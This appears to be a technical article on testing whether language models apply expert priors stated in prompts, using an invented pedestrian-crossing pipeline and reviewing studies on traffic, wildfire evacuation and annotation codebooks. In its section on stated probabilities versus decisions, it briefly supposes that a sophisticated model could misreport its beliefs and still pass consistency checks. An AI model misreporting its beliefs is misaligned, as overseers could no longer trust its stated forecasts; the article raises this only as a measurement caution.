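# Whether language models apply expert priors written in their prompts, and how to test it

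## What an expert prior in a prompt is and what applying it would mean

An expert prior is what a specialist expects before seeing the details of a case. It may be a base rate, such as the share of pedestrians who step out in front of an approaching car, or a tendency of some group or setting, such as older pedestrians crossing at fewer of the gaps in traffic. Statisticians have long put such expectations into their models as numbers. With a language model, a developer can write them in the prompt alongside the case and treat the answer as a prediction based on both. Testing whether it is requires defining how the predictions would change if the model applied the prior.

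### From a record to a probability

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a text plausibly. It is one kind of general-purpose AI system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks. A developer can get forecasts from such a model without retraining it, by describing the task in ordinary words. The text given to the model is the prompt. It begins with the system prompt, which is the same for every case, followed by a description of the individual case.

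A prediction pipeline is the chain of steps from a data record to a stored probability or class. Suppose a pipeline predicts whether a pedestrian will cross in front of an approaching car (the example and its numbers are invented). An observer at the roadside enters a record: age 71, rain, daylight, alone, car 40 metres away at 30 km/h. A template turns the record into a sentence or two of plain English. The software places this description after a system prompt that sets out the task, gives the base rate (40% of pedestrians cross) and lists four rules, each stating one expert prior in a sentence. The model replies with a probability, say 33%, which a few lines of code extract and store. If the user wants a yes or a no, a 50% cut-off turns the probability into "will not cross". Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a similar pipeline to predict whether drivers yield, described in *Large Language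 Models for Pedestrian Safety*.

Each of the four invented rules multiplies the odds of crossing:

| Rule in the invented pipeline | Odds multiplied by | Added to the log-odds | A prediction of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 0.5 | −0.69 | 25.0% |
| Rain | 1.5 | +0.41 | 50.0% |
| Unlit night | 0.6 | −0.51 | 28.6% |
| Walking in a group | 1.4 | +0.34 | 48.3% |

### Odds and log-odds

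The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 40% chance of crossing is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, which means two pedestrians cross for every three who wait. The age rule halves the odds to 0.333. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, here 0.333/1.333, or 25%. If it is also raining, the odds are 0.667 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, and the predicted probability is 33.3%.

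Specialists sometimes mix up odds and probabilities. In the regression behind their prompt, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of a driver yielding were 6.24 times as high where there were restaurants or bars, and they described this as a 524% increase in the "relative probability". If the probability of yielding starts at 40%, the odds rise from 0.667 to 4.16, which is a probability of about 81%. A 524% increase in the probability itself would take it above 100%.

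The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale, multiplication becomes addition. The base rate is −0.405, age adds −0.693 and rain adds +0.405, and the total of −0.693 is 33.3% again. The scale is also useful for testing because the age rule always changes the log-odds by −0.693, whereas its effect in percentage points depends on the starting prediction. The rule takes 15 points off a prediction of 40%, about 8 off 90%, and only 2.4 off 5%, so a tester using percentage points would wrongly conclude that it weakens towards the extremes. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing also measured the weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses their unit, the deciban, to measure language models' updates. Halving the odds is a change of about three decibans.

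Adding up the rules assumes that they are independent, so that age has the same multiplier in rain as in dry weather. Real experts often cannot guarantee this, but the invented pipeline is defined so that it is true.

### Why "did the model comply?" is the wrong question

Much of what developers write in prompts consists of strict instructions, which a model either follows or breaks. For example, *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can check whether a model followed an instruction to write fewer than 400 words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also scores models this way. One of its prompts asks for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs and without the letter "e", and the answer passes only if it meets every constraint.

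A prior, by contrast, describes what to expect before the details of a case are known. Suppose the 71-year-old in the invented record has already taken two steps into the road and the car has braked to a halt. A prediction of 25% would now be absurd, and about 90% would be sensible and consistent with the age rule. The rule should still have a small effect, so the prediction for a 30-year-old in the same scene should be slightly higher. A model that answered 25% for every older pedestrian, whatever else the record contained, would score perfectly on compliance but be useless as a forecaster.

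A coin example shows how data can shift a prior. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model turns a written belief about a coin into a probability distribution. For someone "quite confident" that the coin is fair, it produced a distribution centred on 0.5 that carries about as much weight as a handful of earlier tosses. Eight heads in ten tosses then move the most probable value to 0.667. Without the prior, that value would be 0.8, and if fairness were an unbreakable rule, it would stay at 0.5. In this example the model only translates the belief into a distribution, and a textbook formula updates it. In a prediction pipeline with rules in the prompt, the model has to both interpret the rules and update on the data, using a formula that nobody sees.

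A prior is also different from a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published account of how its models should behave, separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A default changes when someone asks for something else, whereas a prior should change in response to facts about the case, whether or not anyone has asked for anything.

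Models do not make these distinctions reliably. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The researchers gave each model a probability of heads, either as an instruction to assume it, in the strongest version "regardless of any observations", or as a report from a source with a stated track record, which new tosses should be able to correct. They then showed the models sixteen new tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. All six models correctly kept to the instruction. Five revised the reported rate, giving it the weight of between 11 and 288 tosses, while Llama-3.1-8B kept to it as if it were also an instruction. When asked about the next toss instead, Llama-3.1-8B did revise the reported rate, but four models departed from the instruction. The models answered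 without any written reasoning, and a traffic forecast may give different results from coin tosses. But a developer who writes "older pedestrians cross less often" cannot tell from the wording alone whether a given model will treat it as an instruction or as an expectation.

A single prediction cannot show this either. Li and colleagues give the example of an observer who starts with no view about a coin. The observer predicts a 50% chance of heads after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing twenty in forty. One more head raises the first prediction to 60% but the second only to about 51%. Testing a prior therefore means measuring how far it moved the prediction, in which direction, and how much evidence it takes to move the prediction back.

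### Faithful application and three ways to miss it

A model applies a rule faithfully if adding the rule to the prompt changes its predictions for the cases the rule covers, in the stated direction and by about the right amount, and leaves its other predictions unchanged. For the invented age rule, the prediction for a 71-year-old should fall by roughly 0.69 in log-odds, and the prediction for a 30-year-old should stay the same. The amount only needs to be approximate, since few experts would defend their own multiplier to the second decimal place.

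The definition concerns only behaviour. Similarly, in *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) call prompt text an "effective prior" if it systematically shifts the predictions while the data stay fixed, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the model. They also warn that a model may explain a word such as "monotonic" correctly and still return numbers that the word does not constrain, so a good paraphrase of a rule is no evidence that the model applies it. Their experiments also check the "nowhere else" part of the definition. When the models answered each query separately, a warning that the data left many curves possible clearly changed the spread of predictions, while a warning of similar form about the colour and smell of food barely changed it.

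The simplest failure is that the rule has no effect, so the 71-year-old gets 40% with or without it. One possible cause is that what the model learned in training overrides the prompt. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) examines this in formal logic, where a prompt redefines an operator and models keep using the usual meaning. Adding the rule may also change nothing because the model's predictions already match it, for example if the model predicts 25% for a 71-year-old without the rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, allows for this by labelling each of its 642 constraints as going with the model's default behaviour, against it, or neither.

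A rule can also have an effect of the wrong size or direction. The age rule might lower a prediction of 40% to 38% or to 5%, or it might raise it. With several rules in the prompt, the weights may be wrong relative to one another. A model that responds strongly to darkness and hardly at all to age has not applied the expert's knowledge, even if every prediction moves in the right direction.

Another possibility is displacement, in which something irrelevant takes the place of the rule. For example, the invented record might mention that the pedestrian wears a red coat, and the model might base its prediction on the coat. It would then be relying on a spurious correlation, an association that has no bearing on the outcome in the setting at hand. Direct evidence about priors in forecasting prompts has to come from the tests themselves, but irrelevant material can mislead language models on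 other tasks. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), thirty-eight models answered graduate economics problems, and adding a red herring cut the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 43.6%. A model's own words can also distract it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker-playing agent restates a numerical rule for folding, calling or raising, estimates the inputs, and then acts against the rule in 13.9% of decisions, with phrases such as "marginal strength" replacing the comparison of two numbers.

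### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Checking whether the predictions are right cannot show whether a model applied the age rule. In the invented pipeline, suppose 25 of every 100 older pedestrians cross. A model that uses the rule predicts 25%, and a model that ignores it predicts 40%. The 50% cut-off turns both predictions into "will not cross", so each model is right 75 times in 100. Scoring the probabilities separates the two, with a mean squared error of 0.1875 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, but it cannot show that the first model got its 25% from the rule.

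A model may well get a prior from the name of a field. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five models predict numbers from tables in nine scientific domains. With five worked examples in the prompt, adding the correct variable names raised the median R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) by 0.343. Also telling the models to treat the names as informative raised it by a further 0.014. They then built tasks from known formulas in which the examples could not reveal the role of each input. In one, every example beam had equal width and depth, though depth affects bending far more. The predictions followed the roles that the names implied, and swapping the two names typically reversed the predicted relation across the 25 tasks. So a field called "age" may lower a model's forecast even when the prompt contains no expert prior. The strength of the effect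 will depend on the model. On a scale from 0 (the names have no influence) to 1 (the examples have no influence), the five models ranged from 0.04 to 0.81.

A published accuracy figure is weak evidence that a model applied the expert rules in its prompt, because the model might have done as well without them. In the driver-yielding pipeline of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o classified 91.06% of cases correctly, and GPT-4o-mini 70.20% with the same prompt design. The logistic regression from which they drew many of the rules scored 88.08%. One rule was that a speed above 20 miles per hour makes yielding unlikely. But the cars that yielded averaged 10 miles per hour and the others 27, and a model could guess without the rule that a slow car is more likely to stop. The prompt also contained worked examples, a reasoning procedure and a photograph of the site. Yang and colleagues report no run without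 the rules, so GPT-4o's accuracy cannot be attributed to the rules.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model in training can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it has seen. A forecaster that owes its accuracy to field names has the same weakness. It will do well until the pipeline moves to a town where the expert's rule differs from the model's built-in expectation, which is where the developer was counting on the rule.

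A model can also apply an expert's rule faithfully and predict worse because the rule is wrong. When Lei and Cooper told models the wrong family of curve, the predictions fitted worse than when they said the family was unknown, because the models had used what they were told. In the invented pipeline, 60% of older pedestrians might step out at a crossing beside a retirement home. A model that applies the age rule exactly would predict 25%, answer "will not cross", and be wrong about six in ten of them. The error comes from the expert's rule, so switching to a model that follows rules more closely would not help.

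## How expert knowledge is written into prompts

An expert who believes that older pedestrians cross at fewer gaps in traffic may also have in mind a number, a few exceptions and particular cases. A prompt can include any of these. The model has to supply whatever the prompt leaves out, so the form of a rule determines what a tester can expect.

### Six forms of prompt knowledge

The invented crossing pipeline could state its knowledge in any of the following forms. The sample sentences are invented too.

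| Form | Sample sentence | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | "Pedestrians aged 65 or over cross less often." | How much less often |
| Effect size | "Being 65 or over halves the odds of crossing." | The starting odds, and whether the halving also holds in rain or at night |
| Base rate | "At this crossing, 40% of pedestrians step out in front of an approaching car." | How far the details of a case should move the forecast away from 40% |
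| If-then rule with an exception | "If the pedestrian is 65 or over, lower the probability, unless they have already stepped into the road." | How much to lower it, and whether a vague record meets the exception |
| Reasoning steps | "First judge how dangerous the gap looks to the pedestrian, then how long they would wait, then give a probability." | The answer at each step, and how to combine the answers |
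| Worked case | "Woman, 74, dry, daylight, car 35 metres away at 40 km/h: waited." | Which details mattered, and how similar another case has to be |

An expert can easily defend a rule that gives only the direction of an effect, but a tester can check little more than that direction, since a fall of any size satisfies the sample sentence. Most of the rules that Yang and colleagues print from their driver-yielding prompt are of this kind, such as the rule that wider crossings make drivers more likely to yield.

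Effect sizes give the model more information, but they are easy to get wrong. In Yang and colleagues' regression, each extra mile between a crossing and the nearest park multiplies the odds of yielding by 0.017, a fall of 98%. They wrote that each mile closer to a park raises the probability of yielding by 98%, but it is the odds that rise, and they rise about sixty-fold. A tenth of a mile would be a better unit, because every crossing in the data lay between 0.1 and 0.53 miles from a park. The odds rise by about half for each tenth of a mile closer to a park. The part of the prompt that they print gives only the direction of the effect, which the error doesn't change.

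A base rate depends on which cases the expert counts. In the same data, drivers yielded in about 40% of events overall, but in 70% at the crossing with the most events and in none at two others. A model given only the overall figure has to infer from the other fields how unusual a crossing is.

It can be hard to tell what a model learns from worked cases in its prompt. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives a simulated self-driving car a language model that predicts whether a pedestrian will yield to it. The prompt contains six real cases from Toronto, with one pedestrian who yielded and one who did not in each of three age groups (child, adult and senior). Because each group is evenly split, the model cannot learn from the cases that seniors yield more or less often than adults, but it can learn which postures and movements go with yielding. In 112 simulated scenarios, the model classified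 92.3% correctly with the cases and 88.4% without them, a difference of four or five scenarios.

VLM-VPI applies most of its knowledge about age in code rather than in the prompt. After the models identify the pedestrian's age group, the code multiplies the braking distances by 1.4 for a child and 1.2 for a senior. The code applies this rule every time, but it depends on the models identifying the age group correctly.

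### Where the rules go and how a record becomes text

A developer can put rules in the system prompt or in the user's message, next to the record. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) puts the instructions for a classification task in the system prompt and the text to classify in the user's message. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, a system that predicts whether residents leave their homes during a wildfire. FLARE's first two system prompts contain only the statement that the model is an expert at rational reasoning, and the user's message presents the behavioural theory as a question about the particular resident. VLM-VPI presents its worked cases as earlier exchanges between a user and the model, so they look like answers the model has already given.

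Rules in the system prompt are the same for every record, so the model has to work out which ones apply. When the rules are placed next to each record, software can select them case by case. The invented pipeline could include the age rule only when the age field is 65 or more. The model then doesn't have to decide whether that rule applies, but the software may select the wrong rule, so a tester needs to store the full text sent with each record.

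How records are converted into text matters just as much, because a model can apply a rule only if the record includes the information the rule depends on. Yang and colleagues list fields and values, such as a vehicle speed of 6.1 mph and the presence of bars. For missing values, they propose telling the model in the prompt that it may fill the gap or ignore it. VLM-VPI supplies a log of positions and speeds in JSON, a standard format of named fields, and a second model's one-paragraph description of the camera image. The pedestrian's apparent age comes from that image, so an expert's rule about seniors would depend on the second model's guess. FLARE can include residents' answers in their own words, such as "Extremely disabled from stroke", which a conventional regression cannot easily use.

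### Rules drawn from traffic statistics

The driver-yielding pipeline turns a table of observations into rules. Cameras filmed 18 Minnesota crossings without traffic lights in the summer and autumn of 2021, and one trained annotator labelled 3,314 driver-pedestrian encounters in the video. Yang and colleagues reduced more than 50 variables to 19, dropping some because they might reveal the outcome. They then split the encounters into training and test sets.

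Some of their rules come from simple yielding rates. Drivers yielded in 69% of events at crossings with two solid white lines and in 10% at unmarked ones. Other rules come from a stepwise logistic regression, which added and removed variables until only those with a statistically significant effect remained, seven of the original 19. The prompt arranges the resulting knowledge under three headings (vehicle, road and pedestrian), with an instruction to consider each in turn before deciding and two worked cases from the training set.

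The two sources sometimes conflict. Drivers yielded in 51% of events where there were parking lots nearby and in 16% where there were none, but with the other variables held fixed in the regression, parking lots cut the odds of yielding by about four-fifths. The raw rate is presumably higher near parking lots because they tend to be near shops and restaurants, where drivers expect pedestrians. Yang and colleagues give the regression precedence, which makes sense for a prompt with many rules, because a list of raw rates for parking lots, shops, restaurants and apartments would count the same busy street four times. However, one of their worked cases lists a parking lot among the reasons to expect yielding.

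The regression gives oncoming yielding a negative effect, even though drivers yielded 75% of the time when an oncoming driver yielded and 3% when an oncoming driver did not. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to confounding. However, the variable has three categories (the third is that no oncoming driver was involved) and the regression gives it a single coefficient, so the sign may also depend on how they coded the categories. An expert should probably resolve this conflict before writing either version into a prompt.

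Another problem is leakage, which occurs when a rule's author uses the outcomes of the test cases to write it. The regression used only the training set, but the simple rates cover every event, so the outcomes of the test cases helped to produce the rules. For instance, the rate of 29.30% for crossings with thick painted bars is 92 out of 314, and 314 is the total number of events at the three crossings of that type.

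For broad rules like these, the damage is probably small, since leaving out the test cases would hardly reverse a difference as large as 69% versus 10%. A narrower rule could leak much more information about the test cases. At the two unmarked three-lane crossings with a 30 mph limit, no driver yielded in 66 events. Yang and colleagues print no rule about these crossings, but one written from the full data would be right about every test event there because its author had already counted those events.

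The reported scores imply a test set of 537 events, on which GPT-4o made 48 errors and the logistic regression 64. The regression had seven variables, while GPT-4o had the full record, the rules and a photograph of the crossing. The test events came from the same 18 crossings as the training events, and only three of these crossings had the two white lines, so the markings rule may mostly identify those three places. Any of these advantages could explain the 16-event gap, because no ablation (a run with one component removed) separates them. The rules were not enough for GPT-4o-mini, which missed 147 of the 237 drivers who yielded.

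### Knowledge combined with fine-tuning

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report ablations of PedX-LLM, a model that predicts whether pedestrians cross, in *A Vision-and-Knowledge Enhanced Large Language Model for Generalizable Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Inference*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open-weight model, by continuing its training on labelled crossing decisions. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's input combined a text record, features that another model extracted from images, and transportation knowledge.

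The complete system reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions among people who crossed and the share among people who did not, so guessing scores 50% however common crossing is. The visual features contributed 2.9%, and the domain knowledge a further 4.1%. If these are percentage points, the system would score 75.0% without either.

This is better evidence than a single accuracy figure, but fine-tuning makes the 4.1% hard to interpret. A model trained on labelled crossings can learn the effect of age from the outcomes. A sentence about age might then help by pointing the model to a useful field during training, and the direction and size of the effect it states might hardly matter. Measuring what the rules contribute on their own would take four runs, with the original and fine-tuned models each tested with and without the rules.

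Pu and colleagues also tested PedX-LLM on five sites that it had not seen in training, and its balanced accuracy fell to 66.9%. The comparison methods scored at least 18 points lower, so even the best did about as well as guessing. Adding five examples to the prompt raised PedX-LLM's balanced accuracy to 72.2%. General expert knowledge should be most useful at new sites, because the model cannot rely on what it learned about particular streets. Testing the model without that knowledge would therefore be more informative at these sites than at familiar ones.

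Field research can supply such knowledge, but reducing it to a one-sentence rule can lose much of the detail. Three of the PedX-LLM researchers had earlier worked on *Factors Influencing Pedestrian Decisions to Cross Mid-Block and Potential Countermeasures* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which draws on observations of 1,150 pedestrians at 35 sites in Virginia and a survey of 540 residents. Safety awareness and tolerance of delay, both of which vary with age and gender, helped explain where people crossed. The rule "Older pedestrians cross less often" would drop both attitudes and keep only age. It would also be applied to a different decision. The survey was about whether to cross mid-block or walk to a marked crosswalk, whereas a crossing forecast is about whether someone steps out in front of a particular car.

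### A behavioural theory as reasoning steps

FLARE takes its reasoning steps from the Protective Action Decision Model, a theory in which people's perceptions of a hazard shape how they respond to it. The language model first summarises the threat of injury or death that a resident perceived, then the risk they perceived to their home and neighbourhood. Finally, it predicts whether they left.

Much of the rest of FLARE comes from data. Chen and colleagues used surveys from three wildfires in California and Colorado. A regression selects the survey answers most closely related to each perception, and combining the perceptions gives four reasoning patterns. For the training residents, the software tries all four patterns and records which one most often leads the model to the right answer. A classifier trained on these results chooses the pattern for each new resident. FLARE also stores the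 training cases the model got wrong, along with the correct outcome and the model's explanation of its mistake, and adds the most similar cases to each prompt.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, with GPT-4o as the language model. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to residents who stayed and those who left.

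| Version of FLARE | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| Without the theory-based reasoning | 0.773 | 0.706 |
| Without the perceptions | 0.768 | 0.726 |
| Without the memory | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| Without the reasoning or the memory | 0.708 | 0.671 |

The theory-based reasoning appears to help, but the gap between 0.816 and 0.773 is only about three people, assuming a test set of 76 residents, which is consistent with the complete system's scores. Even if the reasoning corrected three predictions and introduced no errors, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in four. Removing the memory, which consists of worked cases with known outcomes, reduced accuracy more.

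None of these runs replaces the theory with other reasoning steps of similar length. A model that listed the resident's circumstances and considered them one by one might do just as well. The ablation therefore cannot separate the effect of the theory of protective action from the general benefit of reasoning in steps, or from the effect of the fitted choice of pattern that accompanies the theory.

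The comparison with plain GPT-4o, which scored 0.738, is also shaky because the two scores apparently come from different mixes of people. Plain GPT-4o's scores imply that about 16% of its test residents had stayed, while FLARE's imply 29%. When Chen and colleagues trained on one fire and tested on another, the results depended on which fire they used for testing. On the Kincade fire in California, FLARE with GPT-4o scored 0.728 and plain GPT-4o scored 0.733. A conventional classifier beat both with 0.800 by predicting that everybody left. On the Marshall fire in Colorado, FLARE with GPT-4o scored 0.756 and plain GPT-4o scored 0.571.

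The content of the steps was often wrong too. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5's scores for perceived risk with the residents' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. When residents rated their risk at 5, the model gave a 3 in 80% of cases. It followed the theory's sequence but missed the extreme perceptions that Chen and colleagues note often drive the decision to leave.

### Codebooks written for human annotators

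Social scientists have long written codebooks so that other people can sort thousands of texts into categories for them. A codebook explains the categories, settles borderline cases and gives examples. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether three codebooks from experimental economics also work as prompts. One separates promises from empty talk in players' messages. The other two grade messages by strategic depth, meaning how many steps the writer has taken in anticipating other players.

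Çelebi and Penczynski's shortest prompt described each category in one line, while the longer one reproduced the codebook almost word for word. For GPT 5.4, the longer prompt raised agreement with human annotators from 47.4% to 81.3% on one strategy task and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the other. On promises, agreement rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that the model could already identify promises without the codebook, whereas the grading of strategic depth is a technical scheme that the prompt had to explain.

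With the codebook's worked examples added, GPT 5.4 reached 88.2% on promises and 84.0% and 81.7% on the strategy tasks. The abstract gives this 82–88% range as the overall result, but the other three models scored between 68% and 87%. Examples alone, added to the shortest prompt, raised GPT 5.4's score by 16.6 points on promises and by 37.4 and 20.4 points on strategy. Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for the codebook and, with the shortest prompt, lowered the score on one strategy task by 11.5 points.

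To test whether length alone matters, Çelebi and Penczynski also added irrelevant text to the codebook, matching the length of the relevant elaboration they had tried in another version. GPT 5.4's results did not change, but smaller models' results did when the prompt contained no examples. Changing the layout made little difference to any of the four models once the prompt included the full codebook.

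These results are encouraging for developers who want to give a model detailed written knowledge, but the researchers scored only messages on which both human annotators had agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. Also, because a codebook defines its own categories, following it closely makes an answer correct, which is not true of an expert prior.

### What a gain in accuracy can come from

If a developer adds four rules to the invented pipeline and accuracy rises by four points, the model may have applied the rules, or it may have given more weight to age, rain and darkness because the prompt mentioned them. In the second case, a neutral sentence naming those fields would produce the same gain. Ma and colleagues got only a small improvement from such a hint in their number-prediction tasks, but those prompts already contained informative field names and worked examples.

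The results with GPT 5.4 make length an unlikely explanation when a large model has a detailed prompt, but it remains possible for a small model such as the one behind PedX-LLM. To rule out leakage, the developer can write the rules from the training cases alone and, better still, test on whole sites that were not used to write them. Placebo and reversed rules separate the effect of a rule's content from the effect of its presence more directly than any of these ablations.

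Chance can also produce a gain. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of classifications changed when researchers ran the same prompt repeatedly, so they compared prompts item by item with McNemar's test. The test ignores items that both prompts got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the remaining items favour one prompt by more than chance would explain. A net gain of four cases could mean that the rules corrected four predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 24 and spoiled 20. The second result would not be evidence of an improvement.

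An ablation that shows no gain is just as ambiguous. The full codebook left GPT 5.4's score on promises almost unchanged, which could mean that the definitions added nothing to what the model had already learned or that the model didn't use them.

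## Preparing the test: expected effects, probabilities and sample size

A tester could reconcile almost any set of predictions with the rule "older pedestrians are more cautious", so a test needs a version of the rule that could turn out false. It also needs a way to read a probability from the model and an estimate of how much that probability varies when nothing relevant has changed.

### Turning a rule into a claim that can fail

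The table turns the sentence into an entry for the invented crossing pipeline.

| Part of the entry | What the sentence leaves open | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whether "older" starts at 60, 65 or 75 | Age field is 65 or more; a missing age does not trigger the rule |
| Direction | Whether caution means waiting, looking for longer or walking to a marked crossing | Lower probability of stepping out in front of the approaching car |
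| Comparison | More cautious than whom | The same record with an age between 30 and 64 |
| Size | Any amount | −0.69 in log-odds, with −0.41 to −1.10 acceptable |
| Exceptions | Whether caution still matters once someone is crossing | Already in the road: between 0 and −0.2 |
| Meeting another rule | Whether age matters as much in the rain | Effects add: with rain, −0.693 + 0.405 = −0.288 |

A short interview can supply the expected effect size and the acceptable range in the table. Suppose 40 of every 100 forty-year-olds step out, and the tester asks the invented expert how many of 100 seventy-year-olds would. The expert answers 25, and would not be surprised by anything from 18 to 31.

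The entry should record whether the expert was comparing pedestrians aged 65 or over with younger adults or with the 40% base rate. Suppose the base rate covers everyone and a fifth of pedestrians are 65 or over. If older pedestrians have half the odds of younger adults, about 43% of younger and 27.5% of older pedestrians cross. If they have half the odds of the base rate, 25% of older pedestrians cross, which is 0.13 lower in log-odds.

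The model also has to turn words into quantities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines this by asking models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". A tester could ask the same about "more cautious". If the model's answer is far from the expert's number, that is a good reason to put the expert's number in the rule, though a matching answer would not show that the model uses that number when predicting.

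Adding the rule should shift the log-odds by the full −0.69 only if the model treats all ages alike without it. If the model already lowers the log-odds by 0.54 for an older pedestrian, the rule should lower them by only about 0.15 more. The tester therefore needs to get the model's predictions without the rule before setting the expected effect size, and may need a test that can detect a small shift.

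### Three ways of getting a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. A tester can ask for a one-word answer and read the probability of "cross", ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "cross", or ask the model to state the probability as a number.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared the costs on four text-classification tasks. The costs below are multiples of the cost of getting only a label from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

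| Method | Cost | How it can mislead a test of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1.0× | It depends on the surrounding text |
| One stated number | 1.7× | It clusters on a few round values |
| Share of four sampled labels | 4.0× | It has only five possible values |
| Mean of four stated numbers | 6.8× | It still inherits the model's rounding |

Token probabilities take little computation to obtain and are finely graded, but many commercial services do not return them. They also change with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answers fixed and varied the text before them. The average probability of an answer was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this difference changed whether token probabilities or stated ones were better calibrated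 (closer to how often the answers were right). Adding a rule to a prompt also changes the text before the answer, so a token probability could move even if the model did not use the rule's information about age.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that if the model reasons in writing before it answers, the first token is part of the reasoning, so its probability does not measure the final answer. Token probabilities also tend to be too extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier work in which token probabilities were much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinions are. A rule's effect in log-odds may therefore look larger when measured from token probabilities than from the model's stated forecasts.

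A more basic problem is that the probability that the model writes "cross" may differ from the probability that the pedestrian crosses. If asked for its best guess, a model that puts the chance of crossing at 25% should answer "wait" every time, so repeated sampling would give 0%. Asking the model to simulate the pedestrian's choice avoids this in principle, but models are often poor at it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described the distribution of human behaviour more accurately than they reproduced it through sampling. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled.

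Asking a model to state a number elicits the right quantity, but the answers can be very coarse. Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values across a whole dataset of film-review sentences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites similar findings, with most values between 80% and 100% and in multiples of five. These numbers expressed models' confidence in their own answers. Forecasts of crossing may spread out more, but they are still likely to be round numbers.

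Rounding distorts log-odds most near 0% and 100%. A step from 40% to 35% is 0.21 in log-odds, but a step from 95% to 90% is 0.75, which is larger than the entire effect of the age rule. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% might show a small effect on some records and none on others. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester has to choose limits to replace them, such as 1% and 99%, before looking at the results.

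Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using token probabilities, where available, to refine the stated number. Their method takes the probability-weighted average of the possible tens digits, multiplies it by ten, and adds the same kind of average for the units digits. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630 without extra model calls. The method treats the two digits as independent, which they acknowledge is an approximation, and it can be inaccurate near a multiple of ten. If a model is equally likely to write 39 and 40, the formula gives 44 when the model writes 39 and 35 when it writes 40.

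The best measure for testing a pipeline is usually the number it stores. The invented pipeline stores one stated number per record, so a token probability that responded well to the age rule would provide little reassurance if the stated number did not.

### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

A model's stated probability might also have little to do with its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, using 200 cases per task and repeating each case five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

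If the model's stated probability contains everything it uses about the patient's condition, its decision should add no information about the true diagnosis once that probability is known. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of task and model. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much by training a separate statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Including the decision reduced the squared error by an average of about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 15% for Llama. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the uncertainty range around the average reduction included zero.

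They also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine combinations, were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern in six, and violated it for Llama on fever. The strongest models' stated probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete summaries of their decisions. Passing both checks would not prove that a model believes the probability it states, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport and still pass.

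In the invented pipeline, code turns the number into "will cross" or "will not cross", so the label always matches the number. If a developer instead asks the model to decide on an action, such as whether a car should brake, the test of the age rule must also cover the actions.

### Asking about records singly or together

Developers often save money by sending many records in one request. Experiments by Lei and Cooper suggest that this can hide the effect of the prompt. Lei and Cooper gave models a few exact points from an unknown curve and asked for its height at other locations, either with a separate request for each location or with one request for all of them. The models gave numbers without written reasoning.

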